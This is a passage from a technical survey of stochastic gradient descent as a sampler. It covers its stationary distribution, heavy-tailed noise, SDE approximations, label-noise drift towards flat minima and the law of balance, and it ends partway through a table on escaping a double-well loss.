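Of the methods in the table, SGD with a full preconditioner came closest to the posterior on all three datasets. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, a relative of Langevin dynamics, did about as well when it also used a full preconditioner, with divergences of 0.8, 0.005 and 1.3. With a single learning rate, SGD beat variational inference on two datasets but was very far from the posterior on the protein data. The diagonal preconditioner did worse than a single learning rate on the skin data. In theory this cannot happen, because a single learning rate is a special case of a diagonal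 preconditioner, so either the assumptions or the noise estimates must have been inaccurate. None of the models has more than about a dozen parameters.

Averaging the iterates offers a way to sample from the posterior without a preconditioner. The average over K steps has a variance of about σ²/(h²K). If the model is correct, σ² = h/B, so averaging over one epoch, where K = N/B, gives a variance of about 1/(Nh), the same as the posterior's. The epoch must be much longer than 1/(ηh) steps in the flattest direction, and η must stay below 2/h in the steepest, so the method works only if N/B is large compared with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

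Mandt and colleagues tested this sampler on simulated data with 10 inputs and 10,000 examples. It gave stable estimates of the posterior variances much sooner than Langevin dynamics or NUTS, a standard sampler that uses full gradients, although its estimate of the smallest variance was slightly biased. They also argue that, under their assumptions, no method based on stochastic gradients can produce more than about one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. If one did, averaging its samples would estimate θ\* more accurately than is possible.

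The stationary spread can also help choose the strength of the prior. For a Gaussian prior of strength λ on M weights, the negative log posterior contains ½λ‖θ‖² − ½M ln λ. Minimising the negative log posterior over θ and λ together fails, because it falls without limit as θ goes to zero and λ to infinity. Mandt and colleagues instead run SGD on θ at a constant rate and update λ at a decaying one. The average gradient for λ is zero at λ = M/E‖θ‖², and the spread of θ keeps E‖θ‖² away from zero. The method does not require a separate training run for every candidate λ. On MNIST and Covertype, its results were similar to those of variational inference.

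### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every θ, the stationary distribution of the SDE has a simple form for any loss, quadratic or not. Its density is proportional to

exp(−2L(θ)/(ησ²)).

In physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^{−E/T}. Here the loss is the energy and the temperature is ησ²/2. If σ² = s²/B, where s² is the variance for a single example, the temperature is (s²/2)·(η/B). The posterior e^{−NL} has temperature 1/N, and setting the two temperatures equal gives η\* again.

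*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) describes how Jastrzębski and colleagues used this distribution in 2017 to argue that η/B controls the width of the minima that SGD finds. (The paper's formula for the density omits the factor 2, and this omission would double the variance in the quadratic case.) *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) cites Smith and Le (2018) among those who raised the learning rate for larger batches, which kept the noise at the same scale and preserved the test accuracy of small-batch training. Mandt and colleagues show that a momentum coefficient β replaces η with η/(1 − β) in the equation for Σ, so momentum changes the size of the distribution but not its shape.

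SGD has a single temperature only if its noise is equally strong in every direction. If H and C have the same eigenvectors, the temperature along eigenvector i is ηC_ii/2, where C_ii is the noise variance in that direction. In linear regression with a correct model, a direction with curvature 1 has 100 times the temperature of one with curvature 0.01. If the eigenvectors differ, the stationary process can also have steady circulating currents, discussed in the section on whether networks reach a stationary distribution.

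### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

Şimşekli and colleagues dispute the first assumption, that the noise is Gaussian. They propose that each component of the noise has an α-stable distribution, which arises as a limit of sums of random numbers with infinite variance. The tail index α lies between 0 and 2, and α = 2 gives the Gaussian. For α < 2, the probability of a value beyond t falls only like t^{−α}, so the variance is infinite. For α ≤ 1, the mean does not exist either.

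To estimate α, they used the fact that the sum of K independent α-stable numbers is typically K^{1/α} times as large as one of them, so √K times for a Gaussian. They pooled the noise of all parameters and batches into one list and compared the sizes of single entries with those of sums of entries. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The estimate was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for sufficiently large versions of AlexNet. Larger batches hardly changed the estimate.

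If this were right, the posterior interpretation would fail. For a quadratic loss, the stationary distribution would also be α-stable, with infinite Σ. Its mean would be θ\* for α > 1 and would not exist for α ≤ 1. The values of α for AlexNet are close to 1. Heavy tails would also let SGD jump between minima, as discussed in the section on several separate minima.

However, the estimate is unreliable. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, point out that the method assumes the numbers are α-stable and cannot test whether they are. It also assumes that the noise components of different parameters are independent and have the same distribution. If every component is Gaussian, but 1% of them have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest 0.01, the method gives α ≈ 1.2 with sums of 1,000 entries, though no component has heavy tails. Li, Malladi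 and Arora also prove that the method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

At intervals during training, Panigrahi and colleagues computed the noise of 1,000 random batches, projected it onto 1,000 random directions, and applied two standard tests for Gaussian data. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise in a ResNet-18 looked Gaussian throughout training. With batches of 256, it looked Gaussian at first but not later, and with batches of 32 it never did. The small-batch noise is unlikely to be α-stable, because sums of α-stable numbers stay α-stable, so the larger batches would fail the tests too. A random direction mixes all the parameters, which tends to make the noise look more Gaussian than it is for any single parameter.

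In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues tested single parameters and explained why the earlier results conflict. They held a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters fixed and computed gradients on many batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10. When they compared the gradients of different parameters at the same step, the gradients followed a power law in 81.8% of steps. When they compared one parameter's gradients across batches, the gradients were consistent with a Gaussian for 66.8% of parameters and with a power law for none. Gaussian noise describes how one parameter's gradient varies from batch to batch, which is the second comparison. The power law in the first comparison reflects the fact that some parameters have much larger gradients than others. Gaussian data would pass such a test about 95% of the time, so the noise of many parameters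 has light tails but is not exactly Gaussian.

The gradient noise has finite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) derives this from the fact that image data are bounded. A simpler argument is that a finite dataset has only finitely many batches, so the noise is bounded at any fixed θ. For a quadratic loss with noise that does not depend on θ, the usual formulas for the mean and Σ then hold whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Li, Malladi and Arora also tested whether this shape affects accuracy. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD and another with full gradients plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance at each step. The test accuracies were 89.4% and 89.3%, compared with 75.5% for full gradients without noise.

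### Power-law tails from multiplicative noise

Heavy tails can arise even if the noise at every θ is light-tailed, because the noise grows with the distance from θ\*. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, study this effect, which the assumption of a constant C excludes. Consider linear regression with one standard normal input x, errors e of variance 1, θ\* = 0 and B = 1. The SGD update is

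θ_{k+1} = (1 − ηx²)θ_k + ηxe.

The factor 1 − ηx² is usually between −1 and 1, but when x² exceeds 2/η, its absolute value exceeds 1 and the step magnifies θ. Over a run of such steps, θ grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the probability of the run falls exponentially. *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes* (2025) describes how these exponentials combine into a power law. The probability that |θ| exceeds t falls like t^{−α}, where α solves E|1 − ηx²|^α = 1.

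The tail exponent α depends on the learning rate η. At η = 0.1, α is about 17, and the tails have no practical effect. The variance, η/(2 − 3η), is then 0.059, compared with 0.053 for constant noise. The table shows the results for larger learning rates.

| Learning rate | Stationary distribution |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Finite mean and variance |
| 0.67 to 1.05 | Finite mean, infinite variance |
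| 1.05 to 2.42 | No mean, infinite variance |
| Above 2.42 | None |

Because the loss is quadratic, the mean of the stationary distribution is θ\* whenever it exists. For η between 1.05 and 2, the stationary distribution has no mean, but the average over runs at step k is (1 − η)^k θ_0, which tends to θ\*. If the mean exists but the variance is infinite, the time average of a single run converges to the mean more slowly than 1/√K.

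Larger batches make the tails lighter. With batches of size B, the variance is finite for η below 2B/(B + 2), which is 1.88 for batches of 32. Bounded inputs can remove the heavy tails, because no step can magnify θ if |x| never exceeds R and η is below 2/R². The learning rates in Dieuleveut and colleagues' experiments, 1/R² and 1/(2R²), satisfy this condition.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove a similar result for a wide class of optimizers and losses, including some non-convex losses. The main conditions are that the update shrinks distances on average, and that with positive probability it magnifies them far from a reference point. The first condition is measured on the worst pair of points for each batch. This is a strong requirement for a neural network because its loss curves downwards in many places.

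The heavy tails of the stationary distribution differ from those that Şimşekli and colleagues proposed for the gradient noise. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) notes that the tail index of the stationary distribution depends on the learning rate, while the tail index of the noise does not.

An SDE with Brownian motion can also produce power laws if its noise depends on θ. In the regression example, the noise variance is 1 + 2θ², and the SDE's stationary density is proportional to (1 + 2θ²)^{−1−1/(2η)}. This is a Student t-distribution with tail exponent 1 + 1/η. At η = 0.1 the exponent is 11, whereas SGD's is 17. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) finds a closer match on real data and suggests t-distributions in place of α-stable ones for the parameters of neural networks. *Power-law Dynamic arising from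 machine learning* (2023) reports that an SDE with parameter-dependent noise matches SGD better than one with constant noise.

### When a stochastic differential equation tracks SGD

Proofs that an SDE approximates SGD usually require a tiny learning rate. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) shows that, when the learning rate is that small, SGD and the SDE give nearly the same averages for smooth functions of θ. Networks are trained at much larger learning rates, and simulating the SDE directly would require computing the full gradient and the noise covariance at a great many small steps.

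Li, Malladi and Arora found a test that takes less computation. Their algorithm, SVAG, replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l. In each small step, it combines the gradients of two independent batches with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large, which makes up for the smaller steps. The algorithm is ordinary SGD at l = 1 and converges to the SDE as l grows. If the results do not change with l, the SDE is a good model of SGD.

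For a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and η = 0.8, the accuracy curves for l from 1 to 32 nearly coincided. With batches of 1,024 and η = 6.4, they approached a different curve from that of SGD. Both settings had the same ratio η/B, so that ratio alone does not determine how SGD behaves.

They explain the failure for networks with normalization layers, whose loss does not change when the weights are rescaled. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step makes them longer, while weight decay shortens them. An SGD step adds η²(‖∇L‖² + tr C) to their squared length on average, but the SDE adds only η² tr C. If SGD has a stationary distribution in which ‖∇L‖² is on average larger than tr C, that distribution and the SDE's cannot agree to within a factor of √2 on all three of the squared length of the weights, the squared gradient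 and the noise. One can therefore measure ‖∇L‖² and tr C in a single run with small batches and predict the largest batch for which scaling η in proportion to B still works. The predictions agreed fairly well with the batch size at which test error began to rise.

The one-parameter quadratic has the same ratio. There, 1 + ‖∇L‖²/tr C averages 2/(2 − ηh), which is the ratio of SGD's variance to the SDE's, so at ηh = 1 SGD has twice the variance. Both have mean θ\*, but for other losses the shift of the mean is proportional to Σ to leading order, so the SDE underestimates the shift too.

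### Noise covariance and curvature in networks

The shape of Σ depends on how C relates to H. A common argument for classification networks trained with cross-entropy is that C ≈ H/B near a minimum. The Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of single-example gradients, equals BC when the full gradient is zero, and it also equals H if the model's predicted probabilities are correct. The stationary covariance would then be (η/(2B))I, as in linear regression with a correct model.

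*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) shows why the argument fails. Each training image has one fixed label, so correct probabilities would have to be exactly 0 or 1, which requires infinitely large weights. Proportionality also cannot hold at every scale of the loss, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and C by 100. Xie and colleagues had already found that the largest eigenvalues of C and H can differ by more than a factor of ten.

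Zhang and colleagues derive a different relation, in which C is determined, to leading order, by the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, whereas H is the average of the Hessians themselves. In the fully connected layers they measured, the noise variance along the eigenvectors of H roughly followed a power law, C_ii ∝ H_ii^γ, with a different exponent in each layer. They prove that γ must lie between 1 and 2 if such a law holds. The measured γ was close to 1 for squared-error loss and larger for cross-entropy.

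The two matrices also had nearly the same eigenvectors. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise along different eigenvectors of H was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C. Another standard measure, the commutator error, can fail to distinguish real networks from random ones because it gives most weight to the few steepest directions.

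If the iterates are stationary and C_ii ∝ H_ii^γ, the variance along each eigenvector is

Σ_ii ≈ ηC_ii/(2H_ii) ∝ H_ii^{γ−1}.

For γ = 1, the stationary distribution has equal spread in all directions. For γ above 1, it is wider in steep directions, whereas the posterior is wider in flat ones. With γ = 1.5 and two directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100, SGD has ten times as much variance in the steep direction, while the posterior has a hundred times as much in the flat one. No single learning rate for all directions corrects this.

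A preconditioner based on C⁻¹ would correct it in principle, but C has no inverse in a network with more parameters than examples. C is built from N gradients whose deviations from their average add up to zero, so its rank is at most N − 1. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so more than 99% of directions have no noise. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that an SDE for training on a finite dataset must reproduce this degeneracy as well as the size of the noise. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little artificial noise to make C invertible. In directions where the loss is also flat, however, there is no gradient to counter that noise, so the parameters would drift without ever becoming stationary.

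## Connected minima and drift towards flatter ones

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in many ways. With D parameters and N examples, an exact fit satisfies N equations in D unknowns, so the exact fits typically form a curve or surface with D − N dimensions. The loss is zero everywhere on this surface, and H has a zero eigenvalue for every direction along it.

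When the minimisers form a surface, H has no inverse, so the formula −½H⁻¹∇³L(θ\*)[Σ] for the shift of the mean fails. The spread of the iterates still produces an average push of −½∇³L[Σ]. Perpendicular to the surface, the gradient of the loss balances this push after a shift of order η. Along the surface, no gradient opposes it, so the displacement grows with every step, and the parameters can travel far from the point where they first fitted the data. The effect that causes a small bias at an isolated minimiser therefore selects among connected minimisers.

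A zero eigenvalue alone does not have this effect. For L = θ⁴/4, the curvature at the minimum is zero, but the loss rises on both sides, so SGD has a stationary distribution. If the loss grows like |θ|^m, the scaling in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* implies that SGD takes on the order of η^{−(2−2/m)} steps to reach that distribution. That is 1/η steps for a quadratic loss and η^{−1.5} for θ⁴, and it approaches 1/η² as m grows.

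### Two weights and one label

Suppose a model outputs the product of two weights, the correct output is 1, and the loss is L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)². The minimisers form the curve uv = 1, and all of them make the same prediction. On the curve, the Hessian H is the outer product of the vector (v, u) with itself, so its eigenvalues are u² + v² across the curve and 0 along it. The curvature across the curve is 16.06 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point with positive weights. Gradient descent with a small learning rate stops at the first point of the curve it reaches.

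SGD with label noise keeps moving. At every step, it adds a fresh random error δ with variance σ² to the label of each example in the batch. At an exact fit with squared loss, the gradient of one example is then −δ times the gradient of the model's output. Since H is the average outer product of these output gradients, the noise covariance is

C = σ²H/B.

The equation HΣ + ΣH = ηC now gives a variance of ησ²/(2B) in every direction perpendicular to the surface. This variance is the same at every point, so a single penalty, ½ tr(ΣH) = (ησ²/4B) tr H, describes the drift everywhere on the surface. The penalty is of order η and each step multiplies its slope by η, so the drift per step is of order η². Drifting a fixed distance therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

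For the two weights, the drift can be calculated directly. Let r = uv − 1 − δ be the error measured against the noisy label. As in Barrett and Dherin's example with the loss ½(y − abx)², one step gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

Without label noise, r is zero on the curve, so u² − v² stops changing there. With label noise, r² is at least σ² on average, so u² − v² shrinks towards zero. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and a start at (4, 0.25), the weights are near (2.4, 0.42) after 10,000 steps and near (1.02, 0.98) after 50,000. They also fluctuate across the curve with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In the long run the two weights are equal, and each has a mean of about 0.996 rather than 1 because of the usual small shift across the curve.

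*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies the same model at larger learning rates. Near (1, 1), u² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²σ²/(1 − η) per step, so the drift speeds up as η approaches 1, where (1, 1) becomes unstable. Above η = 1, plain gradient descent also makes the two weights more equal, because uv keeps oscillating around 1 and r never settles at zero.

### Theorems on label noise

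Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved the first general result in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. Their theorem covers squared loss, bounded label noise and any model whose derivatives up to the third order are bounded. If SGD starts within √η of an exact fit, and tr H has a nonzero slope there along the surface of exact fits, then after η^{−1.6} steps the parameters are, with high probability, a distance of order η^{0.4} away and tr H has fallen by a similar amount. If the slope is zero, the parameters stay within η^{0.44}. These two distances differ by a factor of η^{0.04}, which falls to a tenth only at η = 10⁻²⁵, so the theorem describes a limit of extremely small learning rates, in which the distance moved also goes to zero.

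Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, follow the drift over longer distances by repeating a local analysis at a sequence of points. With λ = ησ²/B, they prove that at some step the run comes close to a point where the gradient of L/λ + R is nearly zero, but not that it stays there. For small η, R is approximately ¼ tr H. The theorem requires a smooth model, a start near a point that fits the data almost exactly, a loss that is not too flat near its minima, and a learning rate that stays a fixed margin below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

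Their result also covers learning rates that are not small. If the eigenvalues of H are h_i, the general form is

R = −(1/2η) Σ ln(1 − ηh_i/2).

R is larger than ¼ tr H because the variance across the surface is ησ²/(B(2 − ηh)), which exceeds ησ²/(2B) in steep directions. A direction with ηh = 1 contributes 1.4 times as much to R as it does to ¼ tr H, and one with ηh = 1.9 contributes 3.2 times as much. Large learning rates therefore penalise the steepest directions most.

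Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the whole path along the surface in the limit of small η. They assume that the minimisers form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction across it, that gradient flow from nearby points ends on it, and that the limiting path stays in this region. Under these conditions, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the position at time T of a random process on the surface. For label noise, this process is deterministic and follows gradient flow on ¼σ² tr H/B, restricted to the surface.

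Their theorem allows any noise covariance. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the limit is a random walk along the surface with a drift towards points where the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of H is smaller. In the model with two weights, that drift is too weak to keep the walk in a bounded region. By the temperature formula, the stationary density would be proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)). For large u, the valley around uv = 1 has a width proportional to 1/u, and the integral of 1/u over large u is infinite, so the density can't be normalized and there is no stationary distribution. Label noise, in contrast, brings the weights to (1, 1).

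Damian, Ma and Lee tested whether label noise moves a network away from poor minima. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay, starting from two points with 100% training accuracy. The first, found by full-batch gradient descent, had a test accuracy of 76%. The second, found by training on random labels until the network memorised them and then on the true ones, had a test accuracy of 48%. From each point they ran SGD with a batch size of 256, flipping each label at random with probability 0.2. The network starting from the first point reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD with a random start, and the one starting from the second came within 1% of it. Test accuracy rose as tr H fell, and larger learning rates gave stronger regularization. With momentum, λ is proportional to the effective learning rate.

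### Sparse regression and the lasso

In the model with two weights, every exact fit makes the same prediction, so the drift doesn't change what the model has learned. With more inputs, the drift also selects which function the model learns. For example, in a linear regression with each coefficient written as a product, w_j = u_j v_j, the drift leads to a solution of the lasso.

The lasso is a form of linear regression that minimises

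‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ|w_j|.

Ridge regression shrinks a coefficient by a proportion, but the lasso subtracts a fixed amount and sets small coefficients to exactly zero. For a single coefficient with loss ½(w − w\*)² and penalty 0.1|w|, the lasso turns 1 into 0.9 and 0.05 into 0. The lasso is useful when only a few inputs matter.

To see why label noise leads to this penalty, let s_j be the mean square of input j. On the surface of exact fits, tr H = Σ s_j(u_j² + v_j²). Because (|u_j| − |v_j|)² cannot be negative, u_j² + v_j² is at least 2|w_j|, with equality when the two factors are equally large. The smallest penalty for given coefficients is therefore

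(ησ²/2B) Σ s_j|w_j|,

which is a lasso penalty with weight s_j on coefficient j.

These weights matter if the inputs have different scales. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 1. The ordinary lasso selects the solution (0, ½), which uses the larger input, because its penalty is ½ and the penalty of (1, 0) is 1. With weights 1 and 4, the penalties are 2 and 1, so label noise selects (1, 0), which uses the smaller input. If every input has the same mean square, label noise and the ordinary lasso select the same solutions.

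Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analyse this effect without taking the noise to zero. Their model sets w_j = θ_j², so the coefficients cannot be negative. Label noise repeatedly multiplies each θ_j by random factors that average 1, which shrinks it over time because, for example, 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. This decreases log w_j in proportion to the noise and to s_j, which adds exactly the gradient of the weighted lasso penalty to the gradient of the loss.

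The theorems of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues concern a continuous-time model of gradient descent with label noise. They assume that an exact fit with few nonzero coefficients exists and that the irrelevant inputs are limited in how strongly they correlate with the relevant ones. If the noise is moderate, the irrelevant coefficients fall to zero exponentially fast. The relevant ones fluctuate around the lasso solution at a scale of √κ, where κ is the step size times the noise variance, divided by the number of examples. If the noise is too strong, all coefficients fall to zero. The theorems don't cover a range of noise levels between these cases.

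In their experiment, 4 of 100 coefficients were nonzero and there were 40 examples. Without label noise, gradient descent and SGD fitted the data but did not recover the coefficients. With label noise, both recovered them to within about 0.0016, the value of √κ.

Li, Wang and Arora prove that this drift can reduce the number of training examples needed. They write each coefficient as w_j = u_j² − v_j², which allows negative values. If only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD recovers them from on the order of k ln d random examples, from almost any starting point. Gradient descent from a large starting point needs on the order of d examples, because the model then behaves like its linear approximation there (the kernel or lazy regime). For k = 10 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is about 92 examples versus 10,000. The theorem requires a sufficiently small learning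 rate but gives no lower bound on it, so it does not limit the number of steps.

Blanc and colleagues give a matrix version, in which the task is to recover a low-rank matrix X = UUᵀ from a limited number of linear measurements. For random measurements, the average of tr H is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of X. Minimising this sum favours low rank, much as the lasso favours zeros. With 2,500 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, SGD fitted the measurements with and without label noise, but the test error fell to zero only with label noise. This took a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

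They also trained two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, on 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, each random start gave a different curve through the points. With label noise, the curves were nearly the same and close to straight lines between neighbouring points. The effect occurs only with at least two layers of trainable weights.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that label noise makes the second layer oscillate, which takes the network out of the lazy regime. It leaves nonlinear networks and classification open. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that Adam's drift under label noise follows a different penalty from SGD's, closer to those designed for sparse solutions. Because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, the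 balance equation gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of H. In the model with two weights this sum is |u| + |v|, which is at least 2√|uv|, and a square root favours zeros more strongly than an absolute value does.

### The law of balance

The two weights became equal because the loss does not change when one doubles and the other halves. Many networks have this rescaling symmetry. For example, multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) show in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* how the symmetry determines where SGD goes.

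Suppose ℓ(u, w) = ℓ(λu, w/λ) for every λ > 0, where u and w are vectors, and let g_u and g_w be the batch gradients. Differentiating with respect to λ gives u·g_u = w·g_w for every batch. The terms of order η in the changes of ‖u‖² and ‖w‖² are therefore equal, and one step of SGD changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by exactly

η²(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_w‖²).

Near a minimum the full gradient is close to zero, so the average change is η² times the difference between the noise variances of the two layers. The layer with the noisier gradient grows. Rescaling makes the gradient of a growing layer smaller, so the process ends when the noise is equally strong in both layers. Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance. They prove it for the SDE, where the equation for ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² has no noise term. The balanced network also has the least total gradient noise of all its rescaled versions.

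For single weights, balance means |u| = |w|, but in larger layers the noise can balance without the norms being equal. In a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, trained on noisy synthetic data, the two noise terms became equal while the norms of the layers were only roughly equal. Ziyin and colleagues also point out that a smaller learning rate η slows the approach to balance, but a long enough run still reaches it.

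Using the law, they calculated an exact stationary distribution for a loss that is not quadratic. In the simplest case, the model predicts uwx, the loss is (uwx − y)², and the data follow y = kx + e, where x is a standard normal input, e is an error of variance σ² and k is positive. The noise is in the data itself, so the gradient noise never vanishes, even without added label noise. After balancing, only the product uw varies, so the problem is one-dimensional. To leading order, the most likely value of uw is k − 3σ²η/B and its mean is k − σ²η/B. The stationary mean is therefore smaller than the true slope k, by an amount that grows with the noise in the data.

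If η/B exceeds the mean of xy divided by its variance, which is k/(2k² + σ²) here, both weights go to zero and the model learns nothing. For k = σ = 1 the threshold is 1/3. Just below the threshold, the fluctuations of uw shrink as the learning rate rises, whereas they grow for a quadratic loss. The stationary distribution is also not unique, unlike in linear regression with a single coefficient, because weights that start at zero stay there.

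This result conflicts with using SGD to sample from the Bayesian posterior. The posterior spreads along the curve of equivalent weights, but the stationary distribution of SGD lies entirely on the lines |u| = |w|, so the KL divergence between them is infinite at any learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing such symmetries from the model before using SGD as a sampler. The two distributions can still be close for the product uw, which determines the predictions.

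### When the noise does not favour flat minima

The drift occurs only if there is noise at the minimum. Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at an exact fit, so SGD stops wherever it first reaches the surface. Blanc and colleagues note that SGD with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with its label too high and once with its label too low. They suggest that data which are hard to fit might have a similar effect, but their theorem does not cover this case.

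Other kinds of noise can also produce drift, but that drift need not reduce a fixed penalty. Σ generally changes from place to place, so the function that the drift reduces changes too. Damian, Ma and Lee construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, so no fixed function could decrease all the way around.

Even where a fixed penalty exists, it need not measure flatness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a product of weight matrices, trained on noisy labels. They assume that SGD selects the minimiser of the loss with the smallest average squared batch gradient, the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for one epoch. Under this assumption, SGD selects the flattest minimiser if the label noise is equally strong in every output and independent between outputs. Otherwise, it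 can select an arbitrarily sharp one.

A network with one input and two outputs shows the effect. Let the outputs be uw₁x and uw₂x, let the input have mean square 1, and let the correct outputs be x and 0, so that uw₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 at a minimum. The trace of H is then w₁² + 2u², which is lowest at u⁴ = ½, where it is 2.8. If the labels have noise variances s₁² and s₂², the total gradient noise is s₁²w₁² + (s₁² + s₂²)u², which is smallest at u⁴ = s₁²/(s₁² + s₂²). This is also the flattest point when the variances are equal. If the second variance is 99 times the first, the noise is smallest at u² = 0.1, where the trace is 10.2. The law of balance leads to the same point, so the conclusion does not depend on sampling without replacement.

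Xu and colleagues found that uneven label noise also led to sharper minima in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, for regression and classification. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during training, the sharpening stopped. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise concludes that the preference for flatter solutions under label noise depends on the model.

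### Do flat minima generalize better?

The idea that flat minima generalize better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. One argument is that parameters in a flat region can be specified less precisely, so they give a shorter description of the data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates this idea from a second assumption, that gradient descent tends to find minima with a large volume around them. It reports theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalize well, and suggests that flat ones may generalize poorly with little data.

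The model with two weights illustrates the main objection. Its predictions are identical at (4, 0.25) and (1, 1), but the trace of H differs by a factor of 8. The same rescaling can make a minimum of any ReLU network sharper without changing its predictions, as researchers pointed out in 2017. Flatness can therefore matter for generalization only when it favours a different function. In sparse regression, it favours functions with small weighted sums of absolute coefficients, which helps if the true coefficients are sparse and the inputs have similar scales.

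*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minimizers of the training loss can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex and smooth and a single parameter vector fits all the data. This result does not depend on rescaling layers. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the parameters, can also lead to solutions that generalize poorly.

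The experimental results also conflict. In the runs of Damian, Ma and Lee, test accuracy rose as the trace of H fell. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, 2025) trained large networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, and found that these regularizers often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test accuracy. Their experiments on synthetic classification tasks suggest that this happens partly because a tighter boundary between two classes makes the minimum sharper, even when the model classifies every new example correctly.

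## Several separate minima and the meaning of the mean

SGD can drift along connected minima without raising the loss. Other minima lie in separate basins with higher loss between them, and SGD can move from one basin to another only when its noise carries it through the higher loss. If it does, the mean of its stationary distribution may lie between the basins, where the loss is higher.

### A loss with two minima

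Let L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 for a single parameter θ. The loss is zero at its two minima, −1 and 1, where the curvature is 2, and it has a local maximum of ¼ at 0. Suppose the gradient noise has the same symmetric distribution at every θ. Suppose also that the loss grows only quadratically beyond |θ| = 2, because the slope of the quartic grows so fast far from 0 that large steps would overshoot.

The mirror image of a stationary distribution is then also stationary. If there is only one stationary distribution, it must be symmetric, so its mean is 0, where the loss is highest between the minima.

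The mean still minimises the smoothed loss, the loss averaged over the displacements from the mean. For small η, nearly all these displacements are close to 1 or −1. If they are exactly ±1 with equal probability, the smoothed loss for m between −1 and 1 is

S(m) = ½L(m + 1) + ½L(m − 1) = (m⁴ + 4m²)/4,

which is lowest at m = 0. But S(m) is the average loss of two models, one on each side of m. At m = 0 both of them sit at minima, while a single model at 0 has a loss of ¼. The curvature penalty does not help either, because it assumes small displacements. Here the second-order expansion gives S(0) ≈ ¼ − ½ = −¼, which is impossible for a loss that is never negative.

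A run spends a long time in one basin before it crosses to the other. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and small η, a formula that Kramers derived in 1940 for chemical reactions gives the mean number of steps until it crosses:

(2π/(η√2)) · exp(0.5/(ησ²)).

The √2 comes from the curvatures at the minimum (2) and the maximum (−1), and the 0.5 is twice the barrier height. The table gives this number for σ = 1 and the number of steps it takes for the starting point's influence within a basin to fall to a tenth.

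| Learning rate | Steps to settle within a basin | Mean steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6,600 |
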